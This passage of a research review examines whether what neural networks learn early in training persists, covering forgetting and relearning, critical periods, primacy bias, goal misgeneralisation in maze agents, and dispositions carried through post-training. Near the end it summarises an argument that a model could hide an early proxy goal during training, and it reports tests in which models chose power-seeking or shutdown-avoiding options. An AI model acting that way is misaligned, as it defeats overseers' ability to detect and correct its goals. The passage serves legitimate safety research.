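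The study shows that the networks kept something of German, but not that they kept it because German came first. Every network in the comparison either learned German first or was never trained on it. To isolate the effect of order, some networks would have to learn French first, then German for the same 8,400 updates, and then French again. If they relearned German just as fast as the German-first networks, past exposure would be enough to explain the result. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, a 2019 paper, suggests that it might be. Its networks learned ten visual tasks in sequence, repeatedly practising the earlier ones, and showed very similar savings for the first task and the other nine. The first task was even at a disadvantage at the start, because learning the second task severely disrupted it, and no later task was disrupted in the same way.

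On average, the traces of the lost language were strongest when early training lasted about 5,000 to 6,700 updates, and they began to weaken when it lasted longer. However, networks that switched from English to French kept stronger traces the longer they had trained on English.

### A lost skill that five updates restored

Relearning can be so fast that "forgetting" seems the wrong word. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained a language model to reason through mathematics problems before answering. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. One version of the model saw 579 worked solutions about eight times each, and another saw 4,480 solutions once each. A third worked on the same 579 problems as the drilled version, but saw a new solution each time. Sheikh then trained all three adapters further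 on material that had nothing to do with mathematics:

| Version | Before further training | After one pass through everyday instructions | After brief, intensive training on instructions | After brief, intensive training on puzzles with bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Each solution once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| New solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

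The percentages are the share of held-out mathematics problems the model answered correctly when it was made to start reasoning before answering. The three versions looked equally good at first, but only the drilled one was fragile. It had practised the same problems as the third version, so its fragility came from seeing the same texts repeatedly.

After the intensive training on instructions, five updates on new worked solutions closed 98 percent of the gap between the drilled version and the one that had seen each solution once. The original reasoning training had taken 140 updates. Twenty updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning, with almost no mathematics in them, worked equally well. Sheikh concludes that the later training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports a comparable result in older and smaller networks,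 where training on unrelated associations could bring forgotten ones back.

The recovery is less remarkable than the comparison of five updates with 140 suggests. The model could already solve 94.7 percent of the test problems before it had an adapter, so the 140 updates mainly taught it to start reasoning on its own before answering. Its original weights also stayed frozen throughout, so later training of the adapter could not have erased the mathematics stored in them. Sheikh also taught the model a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, which the intensive training on instructions wiped out in all three versions. A relearning test on a skill like that would better show whether networks retain skills they seem to have lost.

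### Does a longer start protect a first language?

Many researchers think human language learning has a critical period. People who begin a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who begin earlier. Children who stop using their first language often forget it, but people who stop after childhood rarely do. One explanation is that the brain becomes less changeable as it matures. Another is entrenchment, the idea that learning itself makes a system hard to change. If learning of any kind causes entrenchment, artificial neural networks should show it too.

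Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, found that ordinary language models do not retain a language just because they learned it first. They trained two kinds of model on 600 million tokens (words or parts of words) of one language, going through the text six times, and then on as much of another. The pairs combined English with German or Finnish. The models rapidly lost the first language once training on the second began. They learned the second language at least as well after the first as when they were trained on both from the start, which is the opposite of the human pattern. Going through the first language's text 48 times before the switch did not prevent the loss.

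To produce a critical period, the researchers had to add a constraint. After the first language, they trained the models to reduce the sum

error on the second language + *λ* × (penalty for changing weights that matter for the first)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable *λ*, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second less well, as people who start late do. With a very large one, they kept the first language and learned almost nothing of the second. Early learning became entrenched only because the researchers made the weights harder to change.

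These results contradict the claim that successful learning inevitably causes entrenchment. Earlier, much smaller networks did show it, and Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that modern models have enough spare capacity to avoid it. The results do not prove that human critical periods are innate, since people and language models differ in many other ways.

Speech networks show a similar pattern. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained networks on recordings of adults talking to small children and tested how well the networks could tell speech sounds apart. Networks that spent longer on their first language tended to do better in the second and to lose more of the first. Still, networks that began with French or Japanese never matched networks that had learned only English, even after equally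 long training on English. The gap was largest when training on the first language had been brief. Koga and colleagues note that their procedure gave the bilingual networks an additional round of training, which may itself have harmed performance.

The loss of a first language in these models is compatible with the savings in Plantinga's networks because the researchers measured different things. Constantinescu and colleagues mostly tested what the models could still do without practice. But one of their English tests included some further training in English, and the models seemed to have lost less on that test. The researchers think this is because the models could learn from English again. The training might also have revived something the models had kept, but checking this would require a comparison with models that had never learned English.

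### Agents that learn too much from their first experiences

The strongest claim that early learning does lasting damage came from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The agent stores its past experiences and trains on them repeatedly. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defined primacy bias as a tendency to overfit first experiences in a way that damages later learning. Overfitting means learning the details of particular examples at the expense of general patterns.

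In their most extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on them and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new experiences, it still had not recovered. In a milder test, an agent that trained nine times on its data for each new step also failed. But a fresh network learned quickly from that agent's stored experiences, so the data were good enough and the problem was the old network's inability to learn from them. As a remedy, the researchers periodically replaced some or all of the agent's weights with random ones while keeping its stored experiences, which improved results on many tasks.

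Later work traced much of the damage to inflated estimates of future reward rather than to early memories. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the extreme test on a simpler task and found that most of the agents could recover, though very slowly. During the long training on little data, the agents' estimates had grown far too large, and the agents had to unlearn them before they could make progress. The estimates were wrong even for data the agents had trained on, whereas an agent that had merely overfitted its early experiences would have judged those experiences correctly. When the researchers limited the size of the signals from which an agent calculates its estimates, the agent began learning immediately after the same treatment, without any resetting. In ordinary training, the estimates could also grow out of control at any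 time, not only near the beginning.

Agents that learn from stored experiences also train on the early ones more often. Suppose an agent stores one experience per step and trains on one stored experience picked at random. After *T* steps, it will have used the experience from step *i* about ln(*T*/*i*) times. Over a million steps, that is about 6.9 times for the experience from step 1,000 and 0.7 times for the one from step 500,000. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that agents can keep overfitting early data even after several resets, because old experiences still dominate what they train on. An apparent effect of learning something first may therefore come from training on it more often.

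More recent experiments suggest that the early stages of training still play some role. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to three simulated movement tasks. The agents' ability to learn new things declined most at the beginning of training, and resets helped on the two harder tasks. In the most difficult noisy conditions, however, runaway reward estimates did more damage than this decline.

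Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, extended the idea to language models that are extensively trained before reinforcement learning begins. They first used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, so that they could control both stages. In the initial training, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. The network then received a reward for each correct answer. The more uneven the initial training had been, the longer the network took to master the rare digits. They also measured how many digits the network could get right at least once in several attempts. This number eventually fell in networks that had the initial training, but not in those that began with random weights.

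In language models, reinforcement learning likewise changed the internal features very little, and when the training mixed easy and hard problems, the models improved mainly on the easy ones. But the digits that kept their advantage were common in the initial training, which also included the rare digits, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of being learned early from that of appearing often. The advantage was not permanent either. When Nguyen and colleagues kept training on rare digits or hard problems for long enough, the networks began to forget the common digits and the easy problems.

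## Do goals learned early persist in trained agents?

A network can represent a feature without pursuing it. The traces of German in the speech networks, for example, do not show what a system would seek if it could act. A delivery robot might use the colours of doors to find its way around a building, yet never head for a door because it is red. Researchers infer that an agent has a goal when its actions reliably lead to the same outcome from many starting points, including unfamiliar ones. An early feature could therefore survive in a network even if the early goal connected with it no longer affects what the agent does.

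An agent's behaviour in ordinary training often doesn't reveal its goal, because the intended goal and a proxy lead to the same actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese, so the reward cannot correct a mouse that is only heading for the corner. Researchers can tell the two goals apart by moving the cheese. A mouse that then runs into walls has failed to learn the task, while one that runs efficiently past the cheese to the empty corner has kept its skill and is using it to pursue the proxy. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation.

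A single test of this kind distinguishes only between the goals the researchers thought of. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be seeking cheese or any object that isn't a wall. To learn more, researchers have to offer an agent many different choices.

### Training an agent on one object and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that had learned to seek one object and then learned to seek another. Each maze is eight squares by eight and has a new layout. In the basic version, it contains one coloured shape, such as a red cross. The agent sees the maze as an image and moves one square at a time. It gains 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it.

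Brown and Young trained 12 agents from scratch, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, for 3 million steps each. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black object, which produced 96 two-stage agents.

To test an agent, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had sought in training, and ran 100 mazes for each pair. They then summarised the choices with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rank players. If objects A and B have scores *V*(A) and *V*(B), the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

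1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*(A) − *V*(B))/400))

With a lead of 120 points, the agent picks A about two times in three, and with a lead of 400 points, ten times in eleven. Reaching no object scores zero. To measure how much an agent values a feature such as red, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the red objects. "Value" here means only that the agent tends to go to such objects.

The agents chose between objects consistently, although training had never required them to. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The scores would be meaningless if an agent chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

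Agents usually kept a clear preference for features of their first goal after learning a second. One agent learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross. It still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only to seek the red cross. Across the agents trained on two goals, features found only in the first goal ended up with much higher scores than they had in matched agents whose first goal had a different feature in that place.

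When the two goals shared a feature, the first also changed what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained to seek a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than one trained only on the red cross. It valued the cross shape much less, because it already went to red things and had less need to learn about crosses. Agents often did worse for a while when their goal changed, but some that already sought a feature of the new object did not.

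Reversing the stages gives the best evidence that being learned first matters, because both versions of the agent get the same amount of training on the same two goals. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it appeared in the second goal than in the first. Simple forgetting would have produced the opposite result. When the goals had nothing in common, the order made little difference.

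In these experiments, however, the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so training never penalized an agent that would still have chased a blue diamond. If vestigial circuits survive in bracket-reading networks, they would persist for the same reason.

### Predicting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, for predicting an agent's choices from a description of its training. Instead of training millions of weights, the method simulates how ten numbers would change:

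1. Describe each object by a list *φ* of ten 0s and 1s, one for each of four colours and six shapes.
2. Describe the agent by ten hidden numbers, *w*. The value of an object is *v* = *φ* · *Sw*, where the matrix *S* determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one carries over to others.
3. Convert the value into the probability that the agent reaches the object when it is alone in the maze, *P* = e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*).
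4. Simulate the first stage of training by changing *w* in 100 small steps, each of which increases *P* + *τh*(*P*). Here *h*(*P*) = −*P* log *P* − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *P*), which is largest when *P* is one half, and *τ* is a constant. This term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
5. Simulate the second stage in the same way, starting from the *w* that the first stage left.
6. Predict the agent's choices from the final values, compare them with the real choices, and adjust *S*, *τ* and the starting value of *w* to reduce the error.

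The last step adjusts 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent. Only the training history differs.

The simulated training stops changing *w* when the value of the current goal reaches 1/*τ*. A simplified case shows what follows. Suppose that the target value is 1, all features start at 0, and the agent learns about each feature equally fast and separately. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross now has a value of 0.5 just for being red, so the second stage has to add only another 0.5, which it divides equally between red and cross:

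| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All the effects in the experiment appear here, and none of them requires special protection for early learning. The diamond keeps its value because the second stage never involves diamonds. The cross gains less than it would have alone because the agent is already close to the target. Red becomes stronger, and the order of the stages changes the result.

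Brown and Young point out that psychologists have a similar model of conditioning in animals, the Rescorla–Wagner model, which predicts an effect called blocking. For example, an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

In the fitted method, training on a black cross raises the value of crosses nearly seven times as much as it raises the value of black, which is also the colour of the maze walls. A feature's simplicity or visibility can therefore affect which part of a goal an agent pursues elsewhere as much as the order of learning does.

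Brown and Young tested how much the training history matters by comparing their method with versions that ignored part of it. They used 298 agents, including 190 whose training had sometimes involved a second, unrewarded object. The error below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The last column shows how well each version predicted two-stage agents after its settings were fitted only to single-stage agents.

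| Information used | Error, all agents | Right about the preferred object | Error, new two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.151 | 87.7% | 0.185 |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 87.1% | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 77.3% | 0.264 |
| None (equal probabilities) | 0.368 | – | 0.378 |

Knowing the first goal as well as the last greatly improves the predictions, but knowing their order adds little. Some of the agents had only one training stage, so order could not affect them, and Brown and Young think their method may not yet fully capture order effects. Still, most of the first goal's lasting effect seems to come from the agent having trained on it at all, regardless of when.

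The 87.7 percent figure also partly depends on predicting when an agent will reach neither object. When Brown and Young excluded that outcome and compared only how often the agent reached each of the two objects, the method was right in 79 percent of cases, while the version that used only the last stage was right in 72 percent.

These agents are very small, with 4.8 million weights, and all used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and maze. Brown and Young trained each one only once, although the many similar training histories partly make up for this. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training could weaken the influence of earlier goals. Choices between objects cannot show whether an agent has anything as complex as a plan, because an agent that moves towards whatever looks roughly like a cross would get the same scores as one that represents reaching a cross as its aim.

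### How often must the proxy fail?

An early proxy is less likely to last if later training includes situations in which it leads to the wrong action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common these situations have to be. Their argument assumes that the total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1. If the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions in a fraction *α* of the training mazes, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most *α* on average. If training stops once the agent is within *ε* of the best possible average, the proxy can survive whenever *α* is no larger than *ε*.

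They tested this in three kinds of maze, with *α* ranging from 0.001 to 10 percent:

| Maze | Proxy | Separating mazes needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys that open chests | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |

Below these levels, the agents still did well in the usual mazes but often pursued the proxy when it differed from the goal. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the mazes with a dish. The thresholds are specific to these tasks; in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a different game, 2 percent was enough.

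Designers can do better by choosing training mazes according to regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so the method keeps giving it such mazes. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when only 1 percent of the original mazes separated the goals. The most powerful version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero percentage the researchers tried. But when the same method had to estimate that reward in the task with keys, it did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor.

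Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared agents at the end of training, which does not show whether the agents learned the proxy first. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed agents throughout training in a simplified version of the cheese maze with no inner walls. In the runs they examined most closely, the cheese was in the corner in about 40 percent of the mazes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agents first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Later they pursued the wrong goal, taking a shortest path to the corner and passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, they switched quite abruptly to heading for the cheese wherever it was.

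Elliott and colleagues explain the delay as a trade-off between regret and complexity. In their theory, an idealised learner that has seen *n* episodes favours the behaviour with the lowest value of

*nG* + *λ* log *n*

where *G* is the average regret and *λ* measures complexity. Their estimates of *λ* averaged 28, 126 and 329 for the three stages. A simple behaviour can win at first, but regret counts for more as *n* grows. The learner switches at about the point where *n*/log *n* equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

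Suppose, as an invented example, that the average regret from going to the corner is 0.05 higher than from going to the cheese. With the estimates above, the learner would switch after about 43,000 episodes. If situations that separate the goals were ten times rarer, the difference in regret would be 0.005 and the switch would come after about 540,000 episodes. The theory fits the finding that a proxy lasts longer when it seldom fails. But real training changes one network step by step, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out exactly how it relates to their idealised learner.

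They contrast two views: training may refine an early behaviour and add to it, or replace it with something fundamentally different. They think the second view better explains the sudden switches. However, an agent that stops at the cheese on its way to the corner already has part of the final behaviour, so the last switch could instead be a refinement. It is also unclear from the agents' movements whether the tendency to go to the corner has disappeared. One way to check would be to remove the cheese and see whether a fully trained agent heads for the corner.

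### Do language models keep dispositions from pretraining?

Language models also learn in stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers turn them into assistants by training them on example conversations and rewarding good answers. A model may already have picked up a disposition (a tendency to favour certain kinds of choice) from the pretraining text when post-training begins.

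Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such dispositions last. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights, and for some of them, invented documents about AI systems made up about 1 percent of the training text. One model's documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and another's described them behaving badly. The researchers then asked each model what it would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable option and one harmful option that would help the AI gain power or avoid being shut down.

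Before post-training, the model without extra documents chose the harmful option 45 percent of the time, the model with good examples 9 percent and the model with bad examples 51 percent. After all the models went through the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model without extra documents chose it 34 percent of the time and the model with good examples still 9 percent.

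The good disposition lasted through post-training. However, the model trained on bad examples behaved better after post-training than the model trained without extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily if a model has already learned to represent it.

The good examples also worked when they came late. Without the instruction, the post-trained model that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the harmful option 13.2 percent of the time. A model that saw them only in a final stage, about 1 percent of its pretraining, chose it 15.2 percent of the time, although it had seen far fewer of the documents. As in Brown and Young's mazes, having the experience mattered more than when it came.

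The post-training examples about safety mostly concerned misuse and offensive content, not AI systems seeking power, so they may have done little to change the dispositions Tice and colleagues measured. The researchers also trained each version only once and did not include the reinforcement learning that leading companies use. A choice between two written options is also weaker evidence of a goal than actions over many steps.

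The content of later training can also determine whether a disposition lasts. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and a second copy on 5,000 programming examples. On 30 English questions about the treatment of animals, the model scored 60.2 percent before this later training, 65.2 percent after the programming examples and 35.7 percent after the helpfulness examples. The gain after programming training could easily be due to chance, but the drop after helpfulness training could not.

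Training on programming examples probably left the disposition unchanged because the examples have little to do with moral questions. However, the comparison did not include a model trained without the compassion documents, so we cannot tell from the lower score whether helpfulness training removed everything the model had learned from them. An AI model graded all the answers and may have judged the helpful copy's replies on style as well as content.

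In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the method of later training matters too. They trained 11 copies of a similar Llama model to answer survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. The share of Democratic answers in the examples ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so the copies had very different leanings. The researchers then tried to bring each copy back to an even balance.

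Training the copies to imitate a roughly even mix of new examples balanced all 11, however strong their original leaning. Direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, left them close to their original leaning when the mix was even. It could balance a strong leaning only if a clear majority of the new examples favoured the other side. Some training sequences that included a form of reinforcement learning could not balance certain copies with any mix. In that method, a model samples several answers and learns from the differences in their rewards. If it gives the same answer every time, there are no differences to learn from, which may be why a strong leaning is hard to change this way.

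Models with the same final leaning could also differ in how easily it was overridden. Liu and colleagues tried to override models' answers without further training. This flipped 10 percent of answers from models that had gone from neutral to Republican, but only 2 percent from models that had leaned Republican from the start. The researchers put a wide range of scores in the same category, so the second group may simply have ended up with a stronger leaning. These leanings also came from an earlier round of post-training, so the results show how a disposition can persist, but they don't show that a disposition from pretraining will persist.

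### Why path dependence matters for safety

If training is highly path-dependent, developers could examine a model partway through, when it is less capable, and expect their findings to hold for the finished version. They could also correct a bad goal early and expect the correction to last. But two companies that used almost the same training process might end up with models that behave differently in unfamiliar situations. If path dependence is low, the companies' models should turn out alike, but early checks and corrections could become worthless when the model learns a different solution later in training.

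The main reason to expect high path dependence is that an early solution can remove the errors that would have led the network to learn a different one. For example, the agents that already sought red things learned less about crosses. Early differences in training may also lead to different stable solutions that further training can't easily move between.

Training may have low path dependence, meaning that many routes eventually lead to the same solution. A large network has so many weights that there may nearly always be a gradual path from a worse solution to a better one, and networks that learn arithmetic can erase their memorised answers once they have a general rule. Separate training runs also tend to produce similar results. For instance, at around the same point in training, language models of many sizes suddenly develop attention heads that continue repeated sequences. However,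 low path dependence is hard to prove because networks that behave alike on ordinary inputs can still differ on unfamiliar ones.

Whether early goals persist probably depends on the training procedure, and the maze experiments suggest one reason. With some settings, Elliott and colleagues' agents never went through a stage of taking a shortest path to the corner, but they still ended up heading for the cheese. Their training regularly included mazes in which going to the corner was a mistake, so agents that developed differently ended up with the same goal. Brown and Young's two-stage agents had no such correction when they trained with one object at a time, and their training histories continued to affect their choices. Training history may therefore matter most for behaviour that later training never tests.

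An early goal could also last because a model protects it. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, considers a model that acquires an ambitious long-term proxy goal early in training and later learns enough about its situation to realise that poor performance would lead training to change that goal. The model might then behave exactly as its developers want so that it can pursue the goal later. Unlike a lingering habit, which should show whenever the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, this goal would stay hidden in any such test that the model recognised as part of training. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but considers the assumption that a model would acquire such an ambitious goal one of the argument's weaker points. Developers could also train against such goals before the model understands its situation, though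 they might not think of every possible proxy or know when that understanding begins. The argument also depends on the order in which a model learns things having a lasting effect, and Carlsmith acknowledges that enough training might lead to the same final model whatever the order.

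## Where does the comparison between people and AI systems hold, and where does it fail?

The findings about people invite an argument by analogy about AI:

1. People learn simple theories first and keep them beneath the scientific theories they learn later. The early theories affect their answers again when they hurry.
2. Neural networks also learn simple things first.
3. Therefore, proxies that an AI system learns early in training may remain beneath its later good behaviour and return when the system is under stress.

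The first premise is contested, since part of an adult's delay may come from ambiguous wording, typicality or weak knowledge. The second is true of many networks. But even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the order in which a network learns things doesn't determine what it keeps. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) models how children acquire concepts, using networks that learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Such a network may temporarily assign an item a property that the item lacks, but this mistake disappears when the network learns the finer distinctions. The broad distinction remains as part of the right answer and doesn't compete with it.

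An analogy supports a conclusion only to the extent that the same cause operates in both cases. If adults keep the idea that the sun circles the Earth because they see it cross the sky every day, an AI system might similarly keep a proxy that training keeps rewarding, but not one that training punishes. If adults keep the idea because of innate expectations, we can infer almost nothing from this about a network that started with random weights. Psychologists don't know which cause matters most, so finding more cases of people answering slowly about coats would not be evidence that an AI system has kept a proxy.

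The analogy can suggest experiments on AI systems. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, similarly considers the popular comparison between AI models and fast and slow human thinking useful for generating hypotheses, although the comparison's main prediction failed in Kraishan's own tests.

### Is a proxy like a theory?

An early theory and an early proxy are both simple, and both give the right answer in most situations the learner meets. But a theory also explains things. A child who thinks a throw puts force into a ball can use that idea to predict many kinds of motion, and so makes many related mistakes, whereas a network that identifies cows by the grass around them may make only one kind of mistake.

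Evidence that a system uses a proxy also doesn't show that it learned the proxy early. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved slightly more of them than people did. But for about 27 percent of its correct grids, o3 gave a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers had not intended, compared with about 7 percent for people. In one puzzle, the solver was supposed to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, and then by the numbers that represented their colours.

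The comparison is not quite fair, because people saw pictures, in which colours have no numbers, and the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. More importantly, the models found their proxy rules in the few examples they were given rather than carrying them over from early training.

Finding an early feature inside a finished network does not show that the network still uses it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that researchers can sometimes read a feature from a late layer even though the feature has no effect on the answer. Similarly, people can remember an idea that no longer influences them. A historian of astronomy, for example, can explain how the planets move in Ptolemy's system without being tempted to believe it.

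### What corresponds to a deadline?

The claim that proxies return "under stress" relies on the experiments in which people answer the same question with less time to think. Researchers usually test AI systems with unfamiliar inputs instead, which changes the question but not the amount of computation, because a transformer passes every input through all its layers. The human counterpart of that test is an unfamiliar problem, such as predicting the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube.

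Limiting a model's computation is a closer counterpart to a deadline, and researchers can do this in two ways. A language model makes a separate pass through its network for each word or part of a word it writes, and it can use what it has already written. Making it answer immediately therefore gives it less computation than asking it to reason step by step first, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers can also stop partway through a single pass and work out which answer an intermediate layer favours.

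*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes the parallel with fast and slow thinking as functional rather than mechanistic. The parallel concerns how answers change when conditions change, and people and models may arrive at those answers in quite different ways.

### Answering without written reasoning

The experiment most like the statement-verification task comes from Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They gave language models 1,280 syllogisms, each with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. For example, "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs" together imply that some dogs are cats. That argument is valid but its conclusion is implausible, so a model that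 judges by plausibility will get it wrong. The researchers measured this bias as

content effect = ½ × [(*A*₁ − *A*₂) + (*A*₃ − *A*₄)]

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are a model's accuracy on valid arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions, and *A*₃ and *A*₄ its accuracy on invalid arguments with implausible and plausible ones. The result is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if the model judges by nothing else.

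| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, after reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Valid, implausible | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, plausible | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |

When both models had to answer immediately, they did much worse on arguments in which plausibility conflicted with logic. Written reasoning reduced this content effect from 0.35 to about 0.1 in the first model and from 0.21 to less than 0.02 in the second. Harder logic is unlikely to explain the effect, because the researchers used the same 64 logical forms with both plausible and implausible conclusions.

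The confusion also seemed to persist inside the models after it had mostly gone from their answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activity just before it answered "invalid" from its average activity just before it answered "valid". They did the same for "true" and "false" in a test of plausibility. The two differences pointed in similar directions (0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction). The similarity between the validity difference and two unrelated distinctions was at most 0.13. Reasoning did not reliably reduce the overlap between validity and plausibility, and adding the plausibility difference to a model's activity could still reverse its judgment of validity.

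This looks like an old solution that persists despite good performance, but a model may be susceptible to such interference even if it does not normally use plausibility. The researchers also tested only finished models, so they could not tell whether the models had relied on plausibility first during training.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports a similar pattern in probability problems. The researchers tested eight models with and without written reasoning. Average accuracy was 96 percent on standard problems and 59 percent on counterintuitive ones, and reasoning made much more difference on the counterintuitive ones. However, the standard problems left little room for improvement, and the researchers did not match the two sets for difficulty.

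One of their problems shows that a tempting answer need not be an early or simple one. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep, and the contestant does better by switching. In the new version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door with the unwanted sheep. The host was certain to do this if the contestant had picked the wanted sheep, had a 50 percent chance of doing it if the contestant had picked the car, and couldn't have done it if the contestant had picked the unwanted sheep. The contestant's own door therefore hides the wanted sheep with probability 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds, and switching is a mistake. Several models still recommended switching, applying a correct lesson where it doesn't hold, as physics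 teachers do when they say that all objects land together.

In other experiments, the simple answer did not return when models reasoned less. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) asked four models about the effects of real policies, some of them surprising. For example, when daycare centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for effects most people would expect and by 13.8 points for surprising ones. Yanjie He interprets this as a partial inhibition of intuition.

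When asked the question without further guidance, the models were right on about 70 percent of the surprising cases. Their accuracy on the expected cases was at most 73.3 percent, since it rose by 26.7 points when they reasoned. Whether a case matched intuition therefore made almost no difference to the direct answers, and the gap appeared when the models reasoned. This is the reverse of what happens when people answer in a hurry, although the comparison included only eight surprising cases.

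Kraishan varied how much seven models reasoned about 30 management decisions. Each decision had a neutral version and one with an irrelevant feature that tends to sway people, such as an arbitrary number that pulls estimates towards it (anchoring). More reasoning did not reliably make any model less biased. Only anchoring swayed the models in the same direction as people, while framing a choice as a gain or a loss swayed them in the opposite direction.

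The range of reasoning lengths was narrow, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 620 tokens on average even when it could use 8,192, and GPT-5.1 wrote about 118. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) also tested models with and without reasoning, and found that impossible statistics in a source persuaded them about as much as plausible ones in both cases.

Longer reasoning can even introduce a proxy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which correlated with the real grades at 0.73. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) likewise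 reports that, in tasks about what other people know or believe, longer reasoning was associated with more failures and limiting it helped.

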